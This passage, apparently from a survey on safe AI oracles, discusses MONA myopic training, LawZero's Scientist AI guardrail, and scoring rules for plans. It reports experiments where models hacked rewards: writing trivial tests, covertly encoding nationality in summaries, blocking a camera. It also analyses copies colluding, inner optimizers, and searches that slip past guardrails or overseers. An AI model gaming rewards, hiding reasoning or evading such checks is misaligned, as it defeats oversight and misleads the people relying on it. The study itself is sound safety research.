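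These learners were tiny, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agent's whole strategy was a single number, so we can infer little from the failure rates about a large modern system. The first mechanism is general, though. Suppose a company trains an oracle on single answers, then every three months compares several versions and keeps the one whose clients came back most often. This adds an outer loop with a three-month horizon, and the company may end up with an oracle whose advice makes clients dependent on it.

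### Approval instead of outcomes

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a way to train systems to take useful long-term steps without rewarding them for long-term results. They were concerned about multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. Their definition requires at least two of the steps to be necessary, with neither enough alone.

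Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a_i, in state s_i, that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + 𝔼[ Σ_{j>i} γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) ]

The first term is the reward for the current action. The second is the expected sum of all later rewards, where the discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. MONA drops the second term and trains the agent to maximise

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

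Here r^I is the immediate reward. The approval r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without observing its consequences. Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards.

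In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the two sources of planning "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". In the first, training finds whatever sequences of actions lead to high reward, including some nobody understands. In the second, the reward reflects a person's prediction that a step will be useful. They warn that rewarding outcomes over long periods increases the incentive to pursue instrumentally convergent subgoals.

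The paper compares the methods in three environments. In the two that use language models, both versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

In the first environment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests, so poor programs passed. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on withheld high-quality tests. The researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers to leave room for improvement.

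In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only its summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model avoided the penalty and still scored almost perfectly, because it described the same finances more negatively for some nationalities and then used the tone to decide. Changing only the stated nationality made its decisions much worse. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

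In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results barely changed. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. So the experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can make two steps work together covertly, but weaker evidence that the penalty caused the hiding.

The third environment is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network version, using the published data. The ordinary agent cheated by blocking the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

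MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Another version of the loan experiment replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task. The training was as myopic as before, but the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, because the copy responded to that tone. The paper concludes that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences.

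Overseers have a range of options between these extremes, and each would allow different steps into a plan. The safest is to approve only steps that would help them complete the task themselves. They can allow more by approving any step whose usefulness they can see. They could also rely on a prediction market, but its traders might correctly expect a step to succeed without the overseers learning why. Simulating a step's results brings back more of the incentives of ordinary training, and observing its real results brings back all of them.

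Heath tried to replace the exact approval scores in the camera environment with estimates from trained classifiers, which are closer to what a real overseer would have. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he attributes the failures to too little training. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that approval from classifiers is safe.

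Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can limit a system's performance. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, and proposed it for future systems whose behaviour people could no longer evaluate.

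### Reward horizon and plan horizon

All these designs limit the period in which events can affect the oracle's reward, but they don't limit its plan horizon. The plan horizon is how far ahead the recommended plan is meant to work, which depends on the question.

Suppose a city asks an oracle how to secure its water supply for the next thirty years. The oracle answers once, a panel of engineers rates the plan that afternoon, and the episode ends. The reward horizon is a single answer, even though the plan horizon is thirty years. The engineers rate plans highly if they are likely to keep the city supplied, so a plan may do well by having the city buy water rights along the river before neighbouring towns can. Rating the plans within a minute would not change the oracle's best answer, as long as the engineers ranked them in the same order. If the city had asked only about next summer, buying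 the rights would probably not be worth the money.

MONA is designed for short rewards combined with long plans. The model recommends whatever long-term steps the overseer approves. This excludes steps whose usefulness the overseer can't see, but most instrumentally convergent steps have obvious uses. For example, a city that wants water would benefit from owning more of the river. An approval score that measures only usefulness will therefore favour such steps, and the model can learn to recommend them without ever observing their benefits.

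The overseer can, however, mark a step down for other reasons, such as its effect on the neighbouring towns. This is an advantage over training on outcomes, which rewards a step that works whether or not anybody approves of it. But Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for example by making a human rater expect better results than the action will bring. If the engineers dislike buying out the neighbours, an oracle could earn a higher rating by describing the purchase as a regional partnership.

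The size of the plan makes this harder to catch. MONA addresses reward hacking that takes several steps, and its designers recommend making each step too small to do unacceptable harm. An oracle that writes a thirty-year plan in one answer takes one very large step. The city could instead ask for one decision at a time and review each before asking for the next. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah admit that this might fail too, because the path to a disastrous result could be the one that looks best to people at every step. The city might approve ten modest purchases, each for good reasons, and end up controlling the water of everyone downstream. These reviews would help more if the engineers also tracked the decisions' combined effect.

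### Copies and imitations

Myopia may also fail to remove the oracle's own incentives. A short reward horizon makes later questions irrelevant to an oracle that considers only what its answer causes. Rubi and Johannes describe an oracle they call acausal, which also considers what its answer indicates about the answers of similar systems, including past and future copies of itself.

Suppose such an oracle receives a question that will take six months to resolve, and expects its copies to answer many others in the meantime. It could give a slightly less accurate answer that makes the copies' questions easier. If it alone did this, its reward would fall. But if the copies reason in the same way, its decision to help them is evidence that they will help it too, perhaps by influencing events so that its forecast comes true. Each oracle could then earn more reward than if all had answered independently,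 even though each counts only the reward for its own question.

The prisoner's dilemma experiment contains a simple version of this. Krueger and colleagues say that some myopic learners fail as if they were reasoning that, since they are cooperating now, they probably cooperated last time and should expect a higher reward. The algorithm treated its current move as evidence about its previous move, which it could no longer affect, although it didn't reason about copies.

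Rubi and Johannes hope training will produce oracles that consider only what their answers cause. They can't rule out an acausal oracle, because a capable one would give the same answers in training and behave differently only when it had something to gain. If training did produce one, its advice could include steps that serve the oracles, such as giving them more influence over which questions people ask.

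Farquhar, Lindner and Shah raise a related concern, which they trace to the AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. An agent's goals may differ from the reward it received in training. An agent with long-term goals might use a single step to commit its future selves to a course that serves those goals. MONA gives it no incentive for this, but the kind of agent that does well in training might do it anyway.

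A reader of Rubi and Johannes's post raises a more basic objection. People want an oracle to imitate far-sighted planners because far-sighted planning is useful, but the reader argues that an oracle that imitates them successfully is unlikely to be myopic itself. On this view, myopic imitation of far-sighted behaviour is close to a contradiction.

A network can learn to predict a property developer's next purchase from training that rewards each prediction separately, with no credit for later ones. If the developer buys small, unprofitable plots because together they will make one valuable site, an accurate network will predict those purchases, and anyone who followed its predictions would assemble the site too. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah make a similar point about language models, which are trained to predict one word or part of a word at a time but can write whole paragraphs because they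 imitate patterns that planning beings created.

The objection is therefore right about the content of the advice. An oracle that imitates far-sighted people will recommend far-sighted steps, including acquiring land, money and allies wherever those people would have sought them. This doesn't mean that the oracle has a stake in the results, since the network in this example gains nothing when somebody completes the site. But an oracle that had learned the developer's ambitions as well as methods might make the same predictions in training, and Rubi and Johannes knew of no way to test an oracle for myopia.

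## Training a predictor with no feedback from its own effects

An oracle that learns by imitating people may learn their ambitions as well as their methods. LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build an oracle that learns from human writing without imitating it. Its design, the Scientist AI, is the most fully developed recent attempt at an oracle that does not choose its answers for their effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed the design in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical argument for its safety in 2026.

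LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* explains the motive for this kind of training by distinguishing two kinds of agency. Explicit agency comes from a visible loop around a model that prompts it to keep acting until the task is done. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed. LawZero traces it to the two stages of training a language model, both of which the Scientist AI replaces. Predicting human text teaches the model the goals people express in writing, and reinforcement learning then trains it to behave as a coherent agent.

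### From documents to probabilities

The developers first rewrite the training data so that only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven results appear as plain facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that somebody said something. For example, a web page stating that the Earth is flat becomes a record that a certain source wrote this on a certain date, which is true even though the claim is false.

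The predictor then has to explain these records. When it trains on a record that someone claimed X, the unobserved facts it considers as explanations must include whether X is true. It therefore has to give a probability that X is true, separate from the probability that people say so. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that if flat-Earth pages flooded the internet, a predictor trained this way would learn more about the people who write them without necessarily agreeing with them.

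The training target is a Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after starting from given assumptions and taking all the data into account:

Q(y | x) ≈ P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Q(y | x) is the predictor's probability for statement y in context x, P_0 is the prior (the starting assumptions), and D_n is a fixed dataset of n records. Training minimises an error measure J that is zero only if Q matches the posterior given P_0 and D_n on every query. A second component, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements, much as a proof sketch helps someone judge a theorem, and the predictor assigns probabilities to those too. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest in the narrow sense that its answers, though possibly wrong, depend on the prior and the data and never on the answers' effects.

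A separate program, the scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. The designers describe a harmful event H in ordinary language. Before releasing an answer q, the scaffold gets two more probabilities from the predictor, one for H if people receive q and one for H if they receive nothing. It then calculates

Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, withhold q))

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) and c is the context, which can include earlier queries. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold returns "no prediction". This check is the guardrail. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause a harm on the designers' list, so the user gets no answer.

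Using log-odds makes the guardrail sensitive to changes in small risks. An answer that raises the probability of H from 1% to 2% has a Δ of 0.70, while one that raises it from 30% to 31% has a Δ of only 0.05.

So far, all this is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements that the data rewriting must meet but give no finished algorithm for it, and their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of large amounts of data and computation.

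### The forbidden feedback

Training is consequence-invariant if nothing in it rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor for what its released answers cause, or for what anyone expects or wants them to cause. This condition applies to the error measure, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. It excludes reinforcement learning on outcomes, and it excludes picking the version that proves most accurate after release, because that would favour a version that made its own forecasts come true. A company that kept whichever version its clients returned to most often would also violate the condition. Even a reward for preventing harm is forbidden, because it would teach the predictor to prefer some outcomes to others.

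A predictor scored on events that happen after it answers has an incentive to make its forecasts come true. LawZero compares it to a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup. The player can forecast that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. The Scientist AI's predictor is scored against a dataset that was complete before training began, so its answers cannot change that data. It still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers may also record what happened after an answer and add it to the data for a later training run, as long as nobody uses it for reward in the current run.

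Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, which they illustrate with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the number will move up, that becomes the actual probability. Every announcement in that range is accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't stop the predictor from steering the number. It could keep the number near 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above 10.

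A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat futures alike if they differ only by a swap of outcomes that are indistinguishable under the prior. Up and down are such a pair in this example, so any pull the predictor exerts at one position must have a mirror image at the opposite position. This rules out steering to 10 from both sides, but not steering to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's queries can express, but they don't analyse this. They require the training process to be symmetric, but not every predictor it produces, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly have lopsided errors.

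Forecasts that affect their own outcome need separate treatment. The counterfactual oracle avoids the problem by describing a world in which nobody reads the forecast. The Scientist AI's predictor instead estimates how likely y would be if the scaffold released q, for different values of q, and the scaffold looks for a value that remains correct once people know it:

q = Q(y | x, release q)

For the simulated company whose profit partly followed its published forecast, this rule would give the self-fulfilling 10.5 instead of the counterfactual oracle's 6. When several values satisfy the equation, the scaffold has to choose between futures, as in Heitzig's example of a founder whose startup's chances depended on the published forecast. Bengio and colleagues allow this choice only by explicit criteria that people have audited, such as a lower predicted probability of H. Fornasiere and colleagues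 suggest choosing the value that commits least about the future, and say that getting the predictor to evaluate such hypothetical releases accurately remains an open problem. The forecast still influences events under this scheme, but code that people can read determines how that influence is used.

### The safety bound

Training that never rewards steering might still produce a predictor that steers. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its guarded answers, over the whole period of use, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with giving no answers at all. Their main theorem says that at every step of training

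Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

To define the two factors, they sort all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same error J. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band under the random distribution from which training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band, and training multiplied that fraction by at most a thousand, the chance of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

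The proof takes only a few lines, so the result depends mainly on the claim that both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Suppose the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 users, which would take 100 critical messages to each. The predictor would have to underestimate the danger 10,000 times. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 10^(−20,000). They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They argue that C_bad is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only through accidental correlations with something it does respond to.

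Nobody can calculate either factor directly. Finding many dangerous predictors within one narrow band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it. The argument also requires that the exact posterior be safe behind the guardrail. If it weren't, predictors very close to it would probably be dangerous too, and better training would increase the danger.

Training might create an inner optimizer, a part of the network that pursues an objective of its own. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor with zero error is the posterior, which leaves no room for an inner optimizer. Before the error reaches zero, an inner optimizer could do serious harm only by producing the same pattern of underestimates, and R_shell already covers every predictor with that pattern, whatever the cause. It would also have to keep its influence out of the explanations that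 people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may encode beliefs it can't express in words.

This reply is less reassuring than the figure of 10^(−20,000) suggests. Ten thousand errors would be astronomically unlikely as coincidences, but an inner optimizer would cause all of them, and a single mechanism like that may not be so unlikely. In a forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter remarked in passing that people don't think it would be safer to replace gradient descent with drawing a network's weights at random until the error was low. R_shell is an upper limit on how often that procedure would yield a dangerous predictor, so anyone who shares the commenter's intuition has reason to doubt that R_shell is tiny.

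### Asking for a plan

The predictor outputs probabilities, so something else has to propose the plan. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, assign this to the scaffold, which receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, while the predictor estimates their likely benefits and harms. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Bengio said that once people have an honest predictor, they can choose actions simply by asking it how likely each one is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled critics objecting that it would be too easy to turn the oracle into an agent in this way.

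Suppose a hospital group wants to halve deaths from sepsis in its region within ten years. The predictor gives a plan to train staff and buy faster blood tests a 35% chance of success. It gives a second plan 50%. That plan adds buying the region's twelve independent clinics so that every patient follows one protocol. Both figures are the predictor's true estimates, and it gains nothing from either. If the scaffold keeps the plan with the highest figure, it advises the group to buy out its competitors.

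Fornasiere and colleagues divide the work between a generator, which proposes ideas, and an estimator, which evaluates them. They argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because it can reject a misleading argument from the generator. This division works well for questions of fact, but an estimator that checks whether a plan would work will approve an effective plan that acquires too many resources. If the generator mostly proposes takeovers, the estimator can rank them correctly but can't add a gentler option to the list.

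Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest limiting public users to questions about facts and barring questions about how agents would behave. This would block users from asking what an expert chemist would do to make LSD, and presumably what a brilliant hospital executive would do about sepsis. But a user could still submit the statement "if the group buys these clinics, sepsis deaths will halve", and then try a hundred variations.

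*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, objects that a Scientist AI asked how to cure cancer could list steps that include building an AI agent to do it. In the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter argued that the system is an agent if people act on any advice it gives. Another replied that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even when people try to prevent them. An oracle, this commenter argued, selects its answers by something like truth, so it wouldn't change them to get around people's precautions. The commenter accepted that asking for plans draws more agency out of an oracle, but found this much less worrying than connecting the oracle to the world in a feedback loop.

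The reply is right about the predictor alone, but not about the predictor combined with the search. If the hospital group's board opposed buying clinics, an honest predictor would lower its estimate for every plan the board was likely to block. The scaffold would then pick the plan most likely to succeed despite the opposition, which might be one that first replaced two board members. The predictor would not have changed its answers to defeat the board, but the search would still have found a way around it because the forecasts accounted for the board's resistance.

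Bengio and colleagues' guarantees don't cover this combined system, deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or interactions between several predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes extensions to agents as current research. The exclusion of misuse matters a great deal for plans, because any power gained through a plan goes first to whoever requested it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to concentrate power is probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control, partly because he now sees a way to avoid losing control. He wants international agreements to address the concentration of power.

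### What the guardrail would catch

The guardrail works best against a plan that openly causes a harm its designers have named. One of Bengio and colleagues' examples of H is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor, possibly a third party, beyond a specified threshold. Suppose H is that one organisation controls more than 60% of the region's clinics. An honest predictor would assign H a high probability under the purchase plan, however good the group's intentions. The scaffold would then withhold that plan, but it might choose one that stops at 59% instead.

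The guardrail is also more likely to fail during a search than on ordinary questions. If the scaffold considers 10,000 plans, 2,000 of them are too harmful, and the predictor underestimates the harm of 1% of those, 20 harmful plans get through. The scaffold will probably choose one of them if harmful plans also tend to be the most effective. The safety bound gives little assurance here because it concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, and a single underestimate is enough if the search finds it.

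Bengio told 80,000 Hours about a similar problem. A clever system for choosing actions, trained separately from the guardrail, could learn to find the guardrail's mistakes, as people do when they jailbreak a chatbot. He called the fully adversarial case hopeless. He proposes having one network both choose actions and estimate harm, and training it to avoid actions where its harm estimates are unreliable. The network would also estimate its own uncertainty, so the system could reject questions it can't answer reliably.

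Gradual harm is harder to detect because the guardrail evaluates one release at a time. Suppose α is 0.4 and the hospital group asks about twelve clinics, one at a time. Each answer raises the log-odds of H by 0.35, so the scaffold releases all twelve. The first raises the probability of H only from 1% to 1.4%, but if the increases add up, the twelfth brings it to 40%. Including earlier queries in the context doesn't solve this, since the scaffold still compares each release only with withholding that one answer. A good predictor might predict at the first purchase that eleven more will follow, and count their harm then. But it wouldn't count that harm if it predicted that the group would buy the other clinics anyway.

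Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable releases could add up to a large effect. They suggest a risk budget for the whole period of use but leave the details to future work. Until those are worked out, the guardrail is more likely to stop the group's plan if the whole plan arrives at once. This conflicts with the advice of MONA's designers, who recommend small steps because people can judge them more easily.

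The design is meant to be cautious when people disagree about whether something is harmful. Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours that if a description of harm has several possible meanings, the predictor's probability moves away from 0 and 1, and the system will probably reject the request. This works if the dispute is only about the plan. If H is "unhealthy dominance of local medicine", and the predictor gives it a probability of 1% without the purchases and 6% with them, Δ is 1.84 and the scaffold withholds the plan. But if people already disagree about whether the group is too dominant, both probabilities may be higher. If they are 30% and 35%, Δ is only 0.23 and the plan goes through, although the purchases add the same five percentage points.

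A lower threshold would catch the second case but also block many ordinary plans. Bengio and colleagues note that the rule assumes withholding an answer is the safe choice. That isn't obvious when the question is how to prevent deaths.

The guardrail has no effect on harms that H leaves out. Suppose the designers listed only injuries, fraud and leaks of patient records. Buying every independent clinic would also remove the doctors most likely to notice if the group's sepsis protocol were wrong. The predictor might forecast this accurately if someone queried it, but the scaffold queries it only about the harms in H. LawZero says its training produces neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not a saint either. The predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it has no goal of upholding that principle, so the guardrail covers the principle only if a person thinks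 of it and writes it into H.

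## How a plan can be scored when the answer goes unread

A counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, so a machine must score them. The rules of Armstrong's 2019 contest for good oracle questions required every question to include an automated way of checking the answer. A share price forecast is easy to check because the price exists whether or not anyone hears the forecast. A medical treatment is harder to check because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke pointed out, somebody has to test it during erasures so the machine has a result to compare with the answer.

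Testing a treatment doesn't weaken the original guarantee that the oracle's answer cannot affect the events that determine its reward. The question names the treatment, so doctors give the same drug whatever the oracle writes. A planning question asks the oracle to choose the treatment. People can learn how good its choice was only by carrying it out, and then the answer affects the result.

A few plans avoid this dilemma. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on scoring advice written in ordinary language, rewards a recommended action a with v(a, y), its value to the person asking when the world is in state y. Suppose a town asks how many sandbags to order for the spring. The river's peak doesn't depend on the order, so a machine can wait for the peak and calculate how well any order would have worked, even if nobody placed it. Erasure works as well here as for a forecast. But most plans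 are meant to change the thing people judge them by. The same paper notes that ordinary scoring fails if people always follow the advice and see only the result of the action they took.

Suppose a dairy cooperative asks how to raise the price its farmers get for milk by 20% within two years. Building a shared cold store has a 35% chance of working, and launching a joint brand has a 40% chance. Buying the only two other milk processors in the valley has a 60% chance, because shops would then have nowhere else to buy milk. Let U be 1 if the price rises by 20% and 0 if it doesn't. The cooperative could score a plan in at least five ways, which differ in how closely the score depends on what the plan would do.

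### Carrying out the plan in erased cases

The most direct method is to hand the oracle's plan to a team during an erasure, let them carry it out, and pay the oracle according to the result:

R = I_E · U(outcome)

The expected reward for a plan o is then

𝔼[R | o] = ε · 𝔼[U | E, people carry out o]

The guarantee for forecasts depended on the expected value of F in an erasure being the same whatever the oracle wrote. It fails for plans, because the expected value of U has to differ between them for the reward to distinguish good plans from bad ones. The buyout earns 0.6ε on average and the joint brand 0.4ε, but another answer may score higher than both. The machine calculates the reward from the recorded price, so the oracle could do better by adding a bribe for the clerk who keeps the records. It could also include a step that leads the team to release the oracle, which erasure was meant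 to prevent.

In ordinary cases, people read the plan but can't affect the reward, which is already zero. They still receive the same plan, including the bribe, because the oracle writes its answer before the random draw.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a related warning about oracles whose answers people always read. The worst questions for such an oracle are those where naming an unlikely possibility can make it likely, because the oracle then determines the outcome more than it describes it. A plan that people carry out always has this effect.

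### Running the plan in a simulation

A machine can instead run the plan in a simulator, M, and reward the simulated result:

R = U(M(o))

The simulator can score the plan before anyone reads it, so every answer can earn a reward and the operators don't need erasures. The reward doesn't depend on real events, so the oracle gains nothing by bribing a real clerk or persuading a real reader. The guarantee therefore still holds, as long as the operators fix the simulator in advance and the plan can't tamper with the computer that runs it.

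Holtman's counterfactual planning, which supplied a version of the counterfactual oracle described earlier, applies the same idea to agents. The agent chooses the best action in a constructed world, then performs it in the real one. Holtman introduces such worlds with a dice game in which the red die has a six on every side. For the same roll of the green die, the total is higher than in the ordinary game five times in six, so a betting strategy that does well in the constructed game could lose money in the ordinary one.

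Errors like this matter more in a simulated milk market, because the oracle searches for the plan with the highest score. If the simulator leaves out the competition authority, the buyout might succeed in 90% of runs. A plan that benefits from an error scores too high, and the more plans the oracle considers, the more likely it is to find such a plan.

A perfect simulator would still rank the buyout first, with its true 60%. Holtman mainly worries that a powerful system may achieve a slightly underspecified goal perfectly and cause serious harm as a side effect. Simulation doesn't prevent such harm, because U counts only the price of milk in either world.

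### Forecasting the result of each listed plan

The cooperative could also list the plans itself, have the oracle estimate each plan's chance of success, and choose the plan with the highest estimate. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a market version in 1999, called a decision market. Traders bet on the result of each available action, the decision maker takes the action with the best forecast, and the organisers cancel the bets on the others.

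Bets on an untried plan have to be cancelled because nobody ever sees its results. If the cooperative builds the cold store instead of buying the processors, no one will find out whether the buyout really had a 60% chance. A forecaster therefore loses nothing by making a false forecast about an untried plan, even though that forecast can be the reason the plan is never tried.

Othman and Sandholm, two computer scientists, showed in 2010 that this can make lying profitable. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells their example. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 25%. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens under the chosen plan. If it reports honestly, people choose A and its expected score is

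ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

If it instead claims that A has only a 20% chance, people choose B, for which its forecast is honest. Its expected score is then

0.25 · ln 0.25 + 0.75 · ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56

The forecaster gains 0.13 by getting people to take plan B, which is half as likely to work. This is because B's result is easier to predict and the scoring rule rewards predictability, not because the forecaster prefers failure.

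A symmetric scoring rule treats outcomes alike regardless of which one people want. A scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper if honesty is always a best response and every best response is honest about the plan that people take. Othman and Sandholm proved a general result: no symmetric rule for a single forecaster is quasi-strictly proper when people always take the plan with the best forecast.

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) tested the problem with simulated learning agents. When the decision maker always took the action that looked best, most single agents still gave much the same reports as when it chose at random. But some learned to underreport selectively, as Othman and Sandholm had predicted.

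### Rewarding success as well as accuracy

An asymmetric scoring rule can solve the problem. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes one found by Othman and Sandholm. It gives a score of 2p − p² if the chosen plan succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the reported chance of success. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same rule, written 2oF − o², when an oracle picks its own candidate to forecast. An honest forecaster scores p² on average, so it expects 0.25 if people choose plan A but only 0.0625 if they choose plan B, and it no longer gains by steering them to B. However, the rule works by giving the forecaster a stake in the plan's success.

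Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that this is unavoidable in a wide class of cases. In their setting, an expert recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and the client always follows the recommendation. A decision scoring rule sets the expert's pay based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if the expert maximizes their average pay by recommending the best action for the client and forecasting honestly.

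Their main impossibility theorem takes a proper rule s, the true distribution P of outcomes under the recommended action, and some other distribution P̂. For a client with no private information, it says the following. Suppose P and P̂ have the same expected utility, which lies strictly between the utilities of the worst and best outcomes, and every outcome that is possible under P is also possible under P̂. Then

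𝔼_{O∼P}[s(P, O)] = 𝔼_{O∼P}[s(P̂, O)]

In other words, the expert expects the same pay for reporting P̂ as for reporting the truth. A proper rule can give the expert a reason to be honest about the action's expected utility, but not about anything else in the forecast. Suppose a plan is equally likely to gain the cooperative nothing or €4 million. The expert could report a 98% chance of gaining €2 million and a 1% chance of each real outcome, and still expect the same pay. The cooperative would learn the correct average gain, but not that it has a 50% chance of gaining nothing.

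Rewarding any other kind of accuracy leads to bad recommendations. Suppose the best plan has four equally likely outcomes, while another plan is certain to end badly. Under the Brier score, a standard symmetric rule, an honest forecast scores 1/4 for the best plan and 1 for the bad one, so the expert does best by recommending the bad plan.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from edge cases, every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. Apart from a constant, one of their rules reduces to

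s(m, y) = m·y − m²/2

where m is the expected gain that the expert reports and y is the actual gain. The expert in effect buys m shares for m²/2. If a plan will gain €2 million on average, an honest report earns 2 · 2 − 2 = 2, while claiming €3 million earns only 3 · 2 − 4.5 = 1.5. A plan that really gains €3 million on average earns 4.5, so the expert also does best by recommending the better plan. Nobody may hold shares that pay out when the project fails.

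Rewarding an oracle this way has the same effect as carrying out its plan and rewarding it for the result. Its reward rises with the client's gain, so it benefits from anything that increases the recorded gain. Hudson points out that the client also has to specify a utility function, which is often difficult, and that the method can fail when the outcome changes that function or the client's ability to report honestly. If the cooperative's directors rate the result by how satisfied they are, a plan that replaces them with easily pleased directors would increase the oracle's reward.

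### Removing the incentive to steer the choice

Other fixes give the forecaster no reason to favor one plan over another. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. If people will never try the buyout, two forecasters who disagree only about the buyout will expect to score best with the same report, so at least one of them can expect to score at least as well by being dishonest.

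The decision maker can then divide each score by the probability of taking the action. Suppose the cooperative takes the plan with the best forecast 98% of the time and each of the other two 1% of the time. When it tries one of those two, it multiplies the forecaster's score by 100. On average, this makes the forecast count as much as if the cooperative were certain to test it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly if any question might be graded and the rarely graded ones count for correspondingly more.

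Random choice works only with the right scores. Chen and Kash describe a decision market that picks each of two actions in proportion to its forecast chance of success. A trader who agrees with the market's forecasts of 80% and 70% does best by changing both to 75%, which destroys the information the decision maker needs. Even with the right scores, people must be willing to take the worst action occasionally. Hudson doubts they can commit to this when an action is bad enough, and adds that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

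Erasures can provide the random trials. *Contest*, the announcement of Armstrong's competition, gives the example of choosing one of a million AI safety projects to fund. The oracle says which team it expects to outperform a random rival most consistently. If nobody sees its answer, the funders pick two teams at random, support both for a year and compare them.

The cooperative could use the same method with its three plans. After an erasure, it would draw one plan at random, carry it out without looking at the forecasts, and have a machine score the forecast for that plan. The forecasts affect neither the draw nor the plan's result, so the oracle earns the most by forecasting all three honestly, even under a symmetric rule. When people do read the forecasts, they can choose the plan with the highest one because the oracle's reward is already zero. The original guarantee still fully holds,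 provided that people write the list. But if ε is 1%, the cooperative will attempt the buyout about once in every 300 such questions, whatever its forecast, so it would be wise to list only plans it is prepared to carry out.

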